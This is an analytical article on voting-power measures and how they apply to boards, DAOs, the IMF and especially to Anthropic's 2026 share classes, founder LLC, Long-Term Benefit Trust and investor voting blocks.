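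Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues tested the index on the International Monetary Fund as of March 2025, leaving out three countries whose dealings with the Fund were on hold. The remaining 188 countries all vote in its Board of Governors, with weights that reflect their financial contributions. An Executive Board of 25 directors makes day-to-day decisions, and many of the directors cast the combined votes of a group of countries. With a quota of 50%, nine countries are enough to win a vote in the Board of Governors, and 77 countries have some power. In the Executive Board, seven directors are enough, and only 38 countries have some power. Grouping helps some small members. Guatemala ranks 83rd by voting weight but is among the ten most powerful countries in the Executive Board, while France, Britain and Italy lose power.

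Such an index probably does not suit an AI developer's board. On the nine-member board, the smallest winning coalitions consist of the team of three and two other directors. Each coalition has three players, counting the team as one, so the team receives a third of the power and each of its members a ninth, the same as without a team. Splitting power equally makes sense if the winners are sharing out ministries or money. In a vote on releasing a model, it leaves out the team's advantage of needing only two allies.

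### When the other members also vote alike

All the figures for the line's power assume that the six other directors decide separately. If some of them form a second bloc, the team loses power, and proportionally more if its own members are unreliable. The table assumes that the second bloc is equally likely to vote yes or no, whatever the team does.

| Size of the second bloc | Power of a united team of three | Power of a half-loyal team of three |
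|---|---|---|
| None | 0.781 | 0.405 |
| 2 | 0.688 | 0.350 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.238 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.102 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Against unorganised directors, the half-loyal team has 52% of a united team's power. Against a bloc of four, it has 41%, because when the four oppose a proposal, the team can pass it only if all three of its members and both remaining directors vote yes.

A true counter-bloc, which always votes against the team, reduces the team's power more. If it has three members, the two blocs' votes cancel out and the remaining three directors decide every vote. If it has four, a proposal passes with probability 0.25 when the team favours it and 0.75 when the team opposes it. The line's power is then −0.5, so the team would do better to hide its opinion.

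Enmity between two members can also shift power. *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022) examines the United Nations Security Council, assuming for simplicity that a resolution needs yes votes from all five permanent members and at least four of the other ten. Each of the ten normally has a Banzhaf share of 0.0165. If two of them refuse to support the same resolution, the share of each falls to 0.0150, and the share of each of the other eight rises to 0.0206. A non-permanent member that refuses to support any resolution backed by a particular permanent member has no power, because no resolution can pass without that permanent member's vote.

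Directors may also vote alike because they have read the same test results. Suppose that each of the six other directors has a 90% chance of voting the way the evidence points. They will rarely be closely divided, so a united team of three could change the result in only 11% of votes. But if the team also follows the evidence, it will look extremely powerful, because more than 99.9% of the proposals it favours will pass and almost none of those it opposes will.

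### Estimating cohesion from named votes

If a body publishes how each member voted, analysts can estimate how cohesive its subgroups are. The oldest common measure is the Rice index, which the political scientist Stuart Rice proposed in the 1920s. For each vote, the index is the difference between a group's yes and no votes, divided by their total. It is 1 if everyone in the group votes the same way and 0 if the group splits evenly. Analysts then average it over many votes.

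The Rice index overstates the cohesion of small groups. Three people cannot split evenly, so their lowest possible score on a single vote is 1/3, and if they voted by tossing coins they would average 0.5. A hundred people voting the same way would average about 0.08. An average score of 0.6 would therefore show strong cohesion in a large parliamentary party but very little in a team of three directors.

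Pairwise agreement, the share of votes in which two members vote the same way, has a clearer baseline and can reveal unsuspected subgroups. In the model of a team with a line, two members agree with probability (1 + r²)/2, so an analyst can use the agreement rate to estimate r and then the line's power. But boards vote too seldom for these estimates to be precise. Over 20 votes, two directors who vote by tossing coins have about a 13% chance of agreeing at least 13 times, which is more than the average for two members of the half-loyal team.

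Researchers have much more data on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online bodies whose members vote with tokens and whose rules run as software on a blockchain. In *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that counting each member's tokens makes power look more widely spread than it is, because members with the same interests act as one. They group voters with similar interests and measure how evenly the tokens are spread across the groups. Interests can't be observed directly, so they infer them from voting histories.

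Min-entropy, one measure of spread, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the largest bloc's share of the votes, so a lower number means more concentration. On a nine-member board, it would be 3.17 if every director were a separate bloc, 1.58 with one bloc of three, and 0.85 with a bloc of five. The measure does not depend on the quota. With a bloc of three, it is 1.58 whether the board needs five votes or seven to pass a decision, although the bloc has a veto only under the seven-vote quota.

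Fábrega and colleagues tested the method on Uniswap, a DAO that votes on proposals twice. The first round is meant to build consensus, so votes in the second should be more alike. Average min-entropy fell from 0.7804 in the first round to 0.6601 in the second, which corresponds to the largest cluster growing from about 58% of the tokens to 63%. Measures based only on token ownership would have shown no change.

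The result shows that the method detects agreement, but the agreement came from discussing and revising the proposals, not from a bloc taking control. The method would also need adapting for small boards, because the algorithm the researchers used in their survey of 34 DAOs sorts voters into three clusters. On a board of nine, it would always put at least three directors in the same cluster, even if they all voted at random.

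### Agreement without coordination

Members can agree often without coordinating. Some proposals, such as repairs to a security flaw, are meant to please everyone, and Fábrega and colleagues suggest giving them less weight or leaving them out. Combining several decisions in one vote also makes members' views look more alike, because two members who disagree about the details may both support the package. If a board approves a release date, a safety report and a budget in a single motion, its members' votes will reveal little about what each of them thinks of the safety report.

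Members may also copy one another without agreeing to. DAO participants have told interviewers that they vote with influential members to protect their reputations, an effect known as herding. Fábrega and colleagues conclude that private ballots would make votes more independent. Hiding a company board's votes from the public would not have this effect if the directors can still see how their colleagues vote.

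Even directors who never talk to each other can agree most of the time. If two of them each have a 90% chance of reading the test results correctly, they will vote the same way in 82% of cases. It is therefore useful to compare pairs within the suspected subgroup with pairs outside it who saw the same evidence. If colleagues from one team agree in 90% of votes and unrelated directors in 82%, only the gap of eight percentage points needs another explanation. Coordination could explain that gap, but so could shared training or values. It would be stronger evidence of coordination if members voted together against views they had expressed separately beforehand.

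### Tests of the indices against real votes

The Penrose-Banzhaf measure assumes that people vote independently and are equally likely to choose either side. Researchers can test this assumption because it implies that larger electorates would have closer results in percentage terms. The typical margin would shrink with the square root of the number of voters, so an electorate a hundred times as large would have a margin a tenth as wide.

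Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this with state results from American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. They fitted a curve in which the margin is proportional to the number of voters raised to an exponent. Independent voting implies an exponent of −0.5, but the best fit was −0.16. With that exponent, an electorate a hundred times as large has a margin about half as wide, whereas independent voting would make it a tenth as wide. Margins also declined only slightly with electorate size in elections to both houses of Congress, American state legislatures and European parliaments, and the overall pattern was consistent with an exponent of about −0.1.

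The researchers then tested whether shared swings of opinion explained the failure. They took presidential votes by congressional district, removed each year's national swing and shuffled the districts at random into artificial states. Neighbouring districts no longer moved together in these data, and the best fit was −0.494, almost exactly what independent voting implies.

The data include no nine-member boards, and the finding is about how the closeness of elections changes with the number of voters. But its cause, events that move many voters in the same direction, is still relevant to boards. A recession does this to millions of voters, and an alarming test result can do it to nine directors.

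*Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) tested the indices on individual votes in Germany's Pirate Party. Members voted on proposals under pseudonyms on a website called LiquidFeedback and could delegate their votes to others, so a few "super-voters" cast more than a hundred votes each. The study analysed 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals between 2010 and 2013. For each vote, the researchers checked whether the voter had enough votes to decide the result, given how everyone else had voted. They called this potential power and compared it with what the indices predicted.

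| Index | How it models the voters | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Penrose-Banzhaf | Independent, no leaning towards yes | 1.320 |
| Shapley-Shubik | Common opinion, no leaning towards yes | 0.903 |
| Beta | Independent, leaning towards yes | 2.220 |
| Beta2 | Common opinion, leaning towards yes | 0.627 |

Kling and colleagues designed the last two indices after finding that members approved of about 71% of proposals on average. The Beta2 index did best, but they had fitted its leaning towards yes to the same votes they used to judge it. The comparison between the two older indices avoids this problem because neither was fitted to the data. Of those two, Shapley-Shubik did better, as one would expect if members shared opinions about each proposal.

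Both older indices underestimated the super-voters' potential power. Proposals typically needed two-thirds of the votes, which was close to the usual level of support, so someone with many votes could often change the result. The same could happen on a board. If six of nine members must approve a proposal, and approval follows the pattern found in the Pirate Party, a united team of three would be decisive in 57% of votes, compared with 43% under the Shapley-Shubik assumption.

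The super-voters reversed the other voters' result in only about a third of the votes they could have decided. Without any delegations, 84.9% of all results would have been the same. Kling and colleagues suggest that public voting and the risk of losing delegations restrained the super-voters. Directors who vote in private and are hard to remove have less reason for restraint.

A laboratory experiment gave the indices more support. In *Standard Voting Power Indices Work*, participants with blocks of votes bargained in supervised online chat rooms designed to keep out other political influences. Two standard indices reflected the participants' power, but their vote shares did not. This is compatible with the indices' failures in real elections, because the experiment excluded the loyalties and shared opinions that make real votes move together.

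### Judging rules and predicting votes

The defence that a priori measures are for assessing rules, not opinions, also applies to these tests. *In Defence of Voting Power Analysis* (Felsenthal, Leech and colleagues, 2003) repeated it in response to a critic who had called the approach measurement without theory, but maintained that the theory also leads to testable predictions. Leech justified counting all combinations of votes equally on the grounds that each member has the right to vote either way, so every combination is possible and deserves to count.

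Gelman and colleagues think that even an a priori model should fit the general patterns found in the kind of body it is meant for. They argue that treating all voters equally does not require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely, since a model in which votes move together can also treat every voter alike, and it gives different answers. They accept that rules should not depend on passing political moods. For example, nobody proposes giving Utah extra electoral votes because its results are predictable.

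This objection is strong when someone uses an index to decide how many votes each state or country should have, because the answer depends on how close large elections tend to be. It matters less when comparing two quotas on the same board, since a united team of three has its veto under a quota of seven whether or not the other directors' votes are correlated.

Ingham and Kolodny point out that an a priori measure also cannot identify a persistent minority. Three directors who lose every vote to the same six have as much a priori power as any other bloc of three.

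## Votes in layers: Anthropic's founders, trust and employees

Anthropic's charter makes the votes of its seven co-founders count as one, so they don't have to rely on one another to keep voting together, as directors who form a team do. The co-founders vote among themselves, and their majority decides how to cast the votes of a single share, which carries just over half of all shareholder votes. Another small group, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the directors. Measuring one person's power in such a structure means first finding how often that person decides the small group's vote, and then how often the small group decides the larger vote.

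### Five classes of shares

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The company listed on Nasdaq two months later. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that opened the listing process, describes five classes of common stock.

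| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company the co-founders own (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
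| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | The election and removal of a majority of the directors | No |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding the powers of Class F and Class T as if they were percentages of one vote. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to fill the trust's seats, and the trust has no vote on shareholder proposals.

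Libnanews' *Anthropic*, citing the final prospectus, explains that the company recalculates the weight of the Class F share for each vote to keep it at 50.1% of the total. Issuing more Class A stock therefore does not dilute it. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. This conversion also changes only how Class A holders divide their 49.9%.

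On any general matter that needs a simple majority, a united 50.1% of the votes defeats the other 49.9%. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion Class A shares in the offering, about 15% of the class. Even if those investors and every other Class A holder voted together, they would lose to the founders' one share. They are powerless voters, and the company disclosed in its filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome".

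### Seven founders and one share

The members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member and has no say over the share, as Protos noticed. Each member has one vote, and a majority normally decides how the LLC votes, so any four members can settle a shareholder vote at a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

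A single founder is decisive when the other six split three to three. They can vote in 64 ways, and 20 of these are even splits, so the founder's power is 20/64, or 0.313. Founders who always agree with each other have more:

| Founders who always agree | Yes votes among the others that make them decisive | Power within the LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 0.875 |
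| 4 | 0 to 3 | 1 |

The second step is to find the LLC's own power among shareholders. The LLC holds 50.1% of the votes, so it always decides the outcome and its power is 1. One founder's power over a general shareholder vote is therefore 0.313 × 1 = 0.313. The same multiplication gives the power of a member of a voting bloc that decides its position by an internal vote, and it works for any number of layers as long as the groups in each layer vote independently of one another.

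The founders asked for a majority rather than a large minority, and the same method shows that the extra votes mainly protect them against investors who vote together. Suppose the Class F share had 40% of the votes and ten investment funds had 6% each. The LLC would be decisive whenever between two and eight of the funds voted yes. If the funds voted independently, that would happen in 98% of votes, and one founder's power would be 0.306, hardly less than now. If a common opinion swayed the funds, so that any number of yes votes from zero to ten was equally likely, the LLC would be decisive in only 64% of votes.

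Dario Amodei has a power of 0.313, far less than Elon Musk's sole control of SpaceX, a contrast The Straits Times also draws. If the two Amodeis always voted alike, they would have a combined power of 0.625 and get their way in 81% of votes, because they would need only two of the other five founders to join them.

The founders also own ordinary shares. After the offering, each had about 1.6% of the total votes through these shares, or about 11% for all seven, according to Financial Express. The LLC's rules do not require them to vote these shares the way the LLC votes. A founder who loses an internal vote four to three can therefore vote against the proposal as a Class A holder, although it will pass anyway. The extra shares would matter on a question that needed more than a simple majority. If the quota were two-thirds, seven united founders would have 61.3% of the votes and need roughly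 one in seven of the rest.

All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Under an ordinary one-share, one-vote rule, they would lose most of their votes by doing so. The Class F share prevents this. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep an equal say over the 50.1%. This lets the founders be generous without handing control to investors, but it also means that people with very little money left in the company could keep deciding its shareholder votes.

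### When the founders divide evenly

If no majority of the founders agrees on an instruction, the LLC generally splits its Class F votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 55% of the Class A votes favour a proposal, the LLC casts 55% of its votes in favour, and the proposal has 55% of the total. The public shareholders, who have no power at other times, then decide the outcome by themselves, provided enough of them vote to meet a quorum.

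Seven people who all vote yes or no cannot tie, but six will tie in 20 of 64 cases, or 31%, if they vote independently and each is equally likely to vote yes or no. The number of founders left in the LLC therefore affects the public as well as the founders. In the table, the figures for an even number of founders assume that the Class A holders are equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal.

| Founders remaining | Votes needed for a majority | Power of one founder | Chance that Class A holders decide |
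|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 0.313 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

When the first founder leaves, the other six gain no voting power. The departed founder's power passes to the public shareholders as a group, because they can break ties among the six and so act as a seventh voter. When a second founder leaves, the public shareholders lose that power, because five founders cannot tie. Outside investors therefore have a say only when the number of founders is even.

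Real founders would probably tie less often than they would if they voted by coin toss. They have worked together for years and see the same information, so lopsided votes are more likely than close ones. But they can also create a tie on purpose. If four of seven founders favour a merger and one of the four has doubts, that person can abstain and leave the others split three to three. Neither side then has a majority of the seven, so the question goes to the Class A holders.

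The founders' own Class A shares also count in a vote of this kind. Each founder holds about 3.2% of the class, so if three voted on each side, their shares would cancel out and everyone else would decide the result.

The founders' control has no fixed end date and depends on how many of them remain in the LLC. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, cites the founders' letter to investors, in which they say that ordinary shareholders will take over the extra votes when the LLC has only two members left. Vonk notes that this could be five years away or thirty. According to Libnanews, the number of eligible founders must first stay below three for 90 consecutive days. After a further 450 days, or about a year and a half in total, the company takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Dissolving the LLC can also end the arrangement.

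Until then, control can narrow, because the charter does not require power to stay spread over the seven people who share it in 2026. If only three founders are left, two people can direct 50.1% of the votes.

### The trustees and the directors they elect

General shareholder votes elect three of Anthropic's seven directors, and four founders can choose all three. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. In late 2023, the trust elected one of five directors, and TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* cites a company spokesperson as saying that the number would later rise to three of five. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the trust's record in 2026, dates its majority to April 14 of that year, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The power of the trust's directors has therefore risen from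 0.375, for one director on a board of five, to 1, for four directors on a board of seven, if the four vote as a bloc.

The trust is a small voting body with five seats, four of which were filled when the company filed its prospectus. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit.

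A majority means three votes whether the trust has four members or five. A single trustee's power is 0.375 in both cases, and that of two trustees who always agree is 0.75. But an empty seat gives such a pair a veto, because the two remaining trustees can't outvote them as three could on a full trust. An appointment passes in only 5 of the 16 ways four trustees can vote, compared with half of the ways five can. Two trustees who preferred a four-member trust could keep the fifth seat empty by refusing every candidate.

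If the trustees also choose directors by simple majority, three of them can fill four seats on the board. Four founders can fill the other three, so seven people can choose the entire board. But one of the four trust seats needs an additional approval, as Zinner notes, and whoever gives that approval can refuse the trustees' candidate. The trustees can then fill only three seats on their own, the same number as the founders, and the seventh director may have the deciding vote.

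The trustees can elect directors but cannot command them. In its S-1 filing, Anthropic rules out any trustee authority over daily management or strategy. The directors must use their own judgement when they weigh the company's public purpose against investors' interests. TheWrap's author expects that directors won't easily forget who nominated them, which is plausible but doesn't show how loyal they will be.

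The trustees' power on the board depends on how reliably the four directors they choose side with them. Suppose the trustees oppose something that all three directors chosen by the founders want. Those three need only one more vote, so the trustees win only if all four of their own directors side with them. If each does so 75% of the time, independently of the others, the trustees win 32% of such contests. They win 66% if each does so 90% of the time, and 81% at 95%. To have an even chance of winning, they need each director's support about 84% of the time.

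The trustees can remove a director who votes against their wishes, which may deter some directors from doing so. But removal comes after the vote, so it is poorly suited to a decision about whether to release a model next week. It is better suited to long-running disagreements, such as one over a chief executive whom the trustees no longer trust.

The founders' directors could be less united than this calculation assumes, since nothing obliges them to vote together either. If all seven directors voted independently, each would have a power of 0.313, the same as a founder in the LLC, regardless of who elected them.

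### Who can overrule the trust

A trust's power to elect a majority of the board depends on the rules that protect that power. Before Anthropic's listing, a supermajority of shareholders could terminate its trust, and the Financial Times reported the threshold as 85% of the voting power.

Under such a rule, shareholders with more than 15% of the votes have a veto. Just before the offering, each founder held between 3.6% and 3.7% of the Class A stock, or about 26% for the seven. If the 85% rule had applied to those holdings, any five founders could have blocked the trust's abolition even if every other shareholder had voted for it, while four would have fallen just short. The seven founders could not have abolished the trust alone, because they would also have needed about 80% of the remaining votes, and a few large investors could have blocked them.

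Overruling the trust used to require a very large majority of shareholders. Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the S-1 on his blog thezvi, concludes that under the new structure the founders can overrule it if the employees join them. By his reading, the founders no longer need the consent of outside investors. Outside investors cannot act without the founders, who can defeat them in any general vote.

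Employees take part through Class E, which votes only on specified protections. According to Mowshowitz, their votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. The formula may be meant to give weight to people who will not profit personally from the shares that earn them votes. It also favours early employees, whose holdings are larger.

The power of a few large pledgers depends heavily on how the others vote. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. In a simple model, 5,000 of them share 97% of the Class E votes equally, a handful of early employees hold the other 3% and always agree, and a simple majority decides. If the 5,000 voted independently, as if by tossing coins, their votes would almost cancel out, and the handful would be decisive 97% of the time. If a common opinion swayed all 5,000, so that any level of support among them was equally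 likely, the handful would be decisive about 3% of the time. The second figure is far more realistic for people who work in the same buildings and read the same internal messages.

The same method applies to founders and employees together. Suppose that overruling the trust takes the approval of both groups, and that each is equally likely to vote either way. Each group then has a veto, and the proposal passes in one case out of four. The employees' power to prevent action is 1, because nothing passes without their approval. Their power to initiate action is only 1/3, because changing their vote would make the proposal pass in one of the three cases in which it fails.

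For an individual founder, the second group halves the figure, from 0.313 to 0.156, if four of seven founders are enough. The LLC requires more than a simple majority for some decisions, and a higher requirement would make the trust much safer:

| Founders who must agree | Founders who can block | Power of one founder within the LLC | Power of one founder once employees must also agree |
|---|---|---|---|
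| 4 of 7 | 4 | 0.313 | 0.156 |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 0.234 | 0.117 |
| 6 of 7 | 2 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| 7 of 7 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.008 |

Raising the quota in any voting body lets fewer members block a decision, which the falling figures don't show. If all seven founders had to agree, one who believed in the trust could protect it against the other six and the whole staff.

The employees' veto limits the founders less if employees tend to follow them. The founders run the company, and staff who joined because they admired the founders may believe them when they say the trust has become an obstacle. If employees back a founder majority 80% of the time, their veto stops only one in five attempts to overrule the trust. But employees who have pledged large sums to charity and chose Anthropic for its safety policies might be the hardest to persuade. Nobody has tested this, since the founders have not tried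 to overrule the trust.

Class E expires together with Class F when too few founders remain. The two groups that can jointly overrule the trust will then lose their special votes, while the trust keeps its share and its right to elect most directors. Class A holders will elect the other three directors and decide general matters. Libnanews notes that Class T has its own conditions for amendment, so the trust's powers could still be changed. But Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once the two classes expire, so it would be most powerful after its designers have left.

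At the same time, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Two or three seats will be up for election each year, so replacing four directors by elections alone would take at least two years. Companies once favoured staggered terms like these as a defence against hostile takeovers. Anthropic has also planned for the possible end of the trust's special share. Directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public purpose, but shareholders might then choose directors who interpret that purpose very differently.

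### Is the trust strong enough?

Anthropic justifies the founders' share by describing the seven as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The argument for concentrating votes is that a company developing dangerous technology must sometimes give up revenue, and that investors who could vote out its leaders would not let it. In its prospectus, Anthropic also warns that the interests of the trust, the LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders, and that the structure could make it harder to carry out an unwelcome merger or remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

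This explains why investors should not have control, but not why the founders should. Protos objects that shareholders have to take the founders' suitability on faith, since no vote can change the arrangement. Vonk thinks Anthropic has deliberately removed shareholder oversight, leaving only government oversight. That overlooks the trust, the only body outside the founders' group with the formal power to replace most of the board. How much the structure protects the public therefore depends largely on whether the trustees would ever use that power against the founders.

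Mowshowitz doubts that the trust is the right body for the task, because he considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The backgrounds of the four trustees partly support his view. Anthropic describes the trust as a group with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the four came to it from a career in AI safety research. A defender could fairly reply that their job is to choose directors, which depends more on judging people than on judging models. But if they choose the wrong directors, trustees who cannot assess a risk report themselves will find out late, and probably from the company's own staff.

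The trustees may also not be fully independent of the founders. They have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors, which should protect them from pressure. But they must give the board's Nominating and Governance Committee advance notice of new trustees. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the requirement that this committee be independent. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of the seven founders, on the committee. The notice gives her time to object in private, though not a veto, and trustees who want good relations with the company might listen.

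Some critics have the opposite worry, that a mission-minded body might be too strong. Fortune (2026) describes a Harvard paper in which Fried and Reiter call Anthropic's structure a better model than OpenAI's, though they don't think it has resolved the tension between mission and profit. They count it in Anthropic's favour that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust, but this is a weakness to someone who wants the trust to restrain the company. Fried and Reiter were judging the rules before the listing. Their argument is somewhat weaker now that the founders and employees can overrule the trustees, because a provision that protects investors from trustees who destroy the company's value also protects the founders from the trustees.

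The question of what would happen in a real conflict first came up in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he assured them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap she thought it could.

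Under the 2026 rules, Hadfield has the stronger argument about formal power. The four trust-elected directors are a majority of the board, so together they could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. The founders could not use their 50.1% to vote those directors out, because generally only the trust has the right to remove them. The founders' formal recourse would be to win over the employees and overrule the trust itself. Israel's assurance was more reliable when he gave it in 2023 than it would be now, because the trust then elected only one of five directors.

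## Investors: shares, board seats and conditions on money

In 2023, Anthropic's investors feared a sudden dismissal at the top of the company and asked its lawyer for reassurance. Investors in AI developers can also vote their shares, bargain for a board seat, negotiate vetoes over certain decisions, or attach conditions to their money. Developers have granted these rights unevenly, and some of the largest investors have no votes.

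### One block among a thousand small shareholders

Suppose one investor holds 3% of a company's votes, 1,000 other shareholders divide the remaining 97% equally, and a simple majority decides. The investor has about as many votes as 31 of the other shareholders combined, and decides the outcome when between 485 and 515 of the 1,000 vote yes.

If the 1,000 small shareholders vote independently, as if by tossing coins, the number of yes votes falls between 485 and 515 about 67% of the time. A 15% block decides the outcome whenever that number is between 412 and 588, which covers practically every result.

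If a common opinion sways all 1,000 small shareholders, any number of yes votes from zero to 1,000 is equally likely. The 3% block is decisive for 31 of these 1,001 totals, or about 3.1%. When there are very many small shareholders, the Shapley-Shubik index of a block with a share w of the votes is w/(1 − w), which is 17.6% for a 15% block. Leech takes this formula from earlier work in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*.

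| Block's share of the votes | Decisive if the others vote independently | Decisive if a common opinion sways the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 67% | 3.1% |
| 5% | 91% | 5.3% |
| 15% | over 99.99% | 17.6% |
| 30% | over 99.99% | 42.9% |

The two columns differ so much because independent votes cancel out more completely as their number grows. The 3% block would be decisive 24% of the time with 100 small shareholders instead of 1,000, and 99.8% of the time with 10,000. Votes influenced by a common opinion don't cancel out in this way, so the last column hardly depends on the number of shareholders.

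Real shareholders probably fall somewhere between the two. *Information and Preferences in Shareholder Voting* (Barry, Pinnington and Zhao, 2025) estimates a model from the voting records of large American mutual funds. In the model, shareholders' beliefs are correlated because they receive the same public information. Suppose this information can move each small shareholder's chance of voting yes between 40% and 60%. The 3% block is then decisive in about 15% of votes, and the 15% block in about 86%. A modest amount of shared opinion therefore removes most of the small block's power but little of the large one's.

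Low turnout strengthens any investor who always votes. If only half of the small shareholders vote, the 3% block is decisive 83% of the time under independent voting. Under a common opinion, the 3% block is decisive 6.2% of the time and the 15% block 35.3% of the time, double their figures at full turnout.

Institutional investors can reduce a large shareholder's power when they follow the same voting advice. According to *Will Tenure Voting Give Corporate Managers Lifetime Tenure?*, passive shareholders tend to delegate their votes to Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises funds on how to vote. Suppose 20% of the votes follow an adviser's recommendation, one investor holds 15%, and 1,000 independent shareholders hold the other 65%. The small shareholders give each side about 32.5%, and the adviser's followers bring one side to about 52.5%. The investor then changes fewer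 than 1% of results, but would almost always be decisive if the adviser's followers voted separately.

### When a minority stake amounts to control

The distribution of the other shares matters just as much in real companies. In *Shareholder Voting Power and Ownership Control of Companies*, Leech (2002) studied 444 British companies with no majority shareholder, using 1985 and 1986 records of every holding above 0.25%. He calculated how often the largest shareholder would be decisive if all the others voted independently.

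| Company | Largest holding | Second-largest holding | Power of the largest shareholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Life | 22.2% | 3.5% | over 0.999 |
| Liberty | 22.6% | 22.6% | 0.50 |
| Securicor | 31.6% | 7.3% | 0.997 |
| Bulgin | 31.0% | 22.2% | 0.86 |

A 22% stake gave almost complete control of Sun Life, but a 22% stake in Liberty gave only half as much power because another shareholder held nearly as many shares. Leech also found that the six largest shareholders, voting as a bloc, would have been decisive more than 99.99% of the time in three-quarters of the companies. Those six owned a majority of the shares in only 30% of the companies.

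Leech tested the Shapley-Shubik and Penrose-Banzhaf indices against expert opinion about which shareholders really control companies. In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means concluded from case studies that about 20% of the votes was often enough for working control, and the London Stock Exchange later set its own threshold at 30%. In the 85 companies whose largest shareholder held between 20% and 30%, the Shapley-Shubik index never exceeded 0.5, while the Penrose-Banzhaf index, converted to shares of total power, ranged from 0.16 to 1. Leech therefore rejected the Shapley-Shubik index as a measure of shareholder control.

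Leech's evidence that large minority shareholders usually get their way is good, but it does not establish that the other shareholders vote independently, because low turnout could explain much of the same pattern. A 30% block has a Shapley-Shubik index of 43% if everyone votes and 86% if the holders of only half the other shares do. Leech also warned against judging power from votes at annual meetings, because many fund managers avoided voting and either backed the management or pressed it in private.

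Whether an investor controls a company matters legally in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, because controlling shareholders owe duties to the other shareholders. A Delaware court treated Elon Musk as Tesla's controlling shareholder although he held only 22% of its votes. In March 2025 the state's lawmakers narrowed the definition. A shareholder without a majority now needs at least a third of the votes and the ability to exercise managerial authority, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Validity of DGCL Amendments*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) explains that a contractual right to appoint most of the board also makes a shareholder controlling. Delaware's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on February 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of DGCL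 Amendments Adopted as SB 21*.

In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shareholder Voting Power* (2026), Jonathon Zytnick, a law professor at Georgetown, summarises his test of the one-third threshold on American public companies. Largest shareholders with between 25% and 30% of the votes typically held more than the next four shareholders combined. About two-thirds of them were decisive in more than 80% of the possible coalitions, and nearly a third in more than 99%. Some with only about 20% of the votes were also decisive in more than 99% of coalitions. The size of the largest stake explained only about half of the variation in power between companies. Adding the concentration of the other large holdings raised this to 84%.

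Zytnick suggests judging control by how hard it would be to outvote the shareholder. To outvote an investor with 28% of the votes, opponents need 50 of the remaining 72 percentage points, or 69% of the other votes. If half of those other votes are never cast, opponents need 89% of the rest. This calculation requires no assumption about whether shareholders vote independently, so it is a better basis for a legal test than the figures of 80% and 99%, which count every coalition equally. *Controlling non-controlling shareholders* instead proposes a test based on the Shapley-Shubik index. A 28% shareholder could score at most 39% on that index, so a court's choice of index might decide the case.

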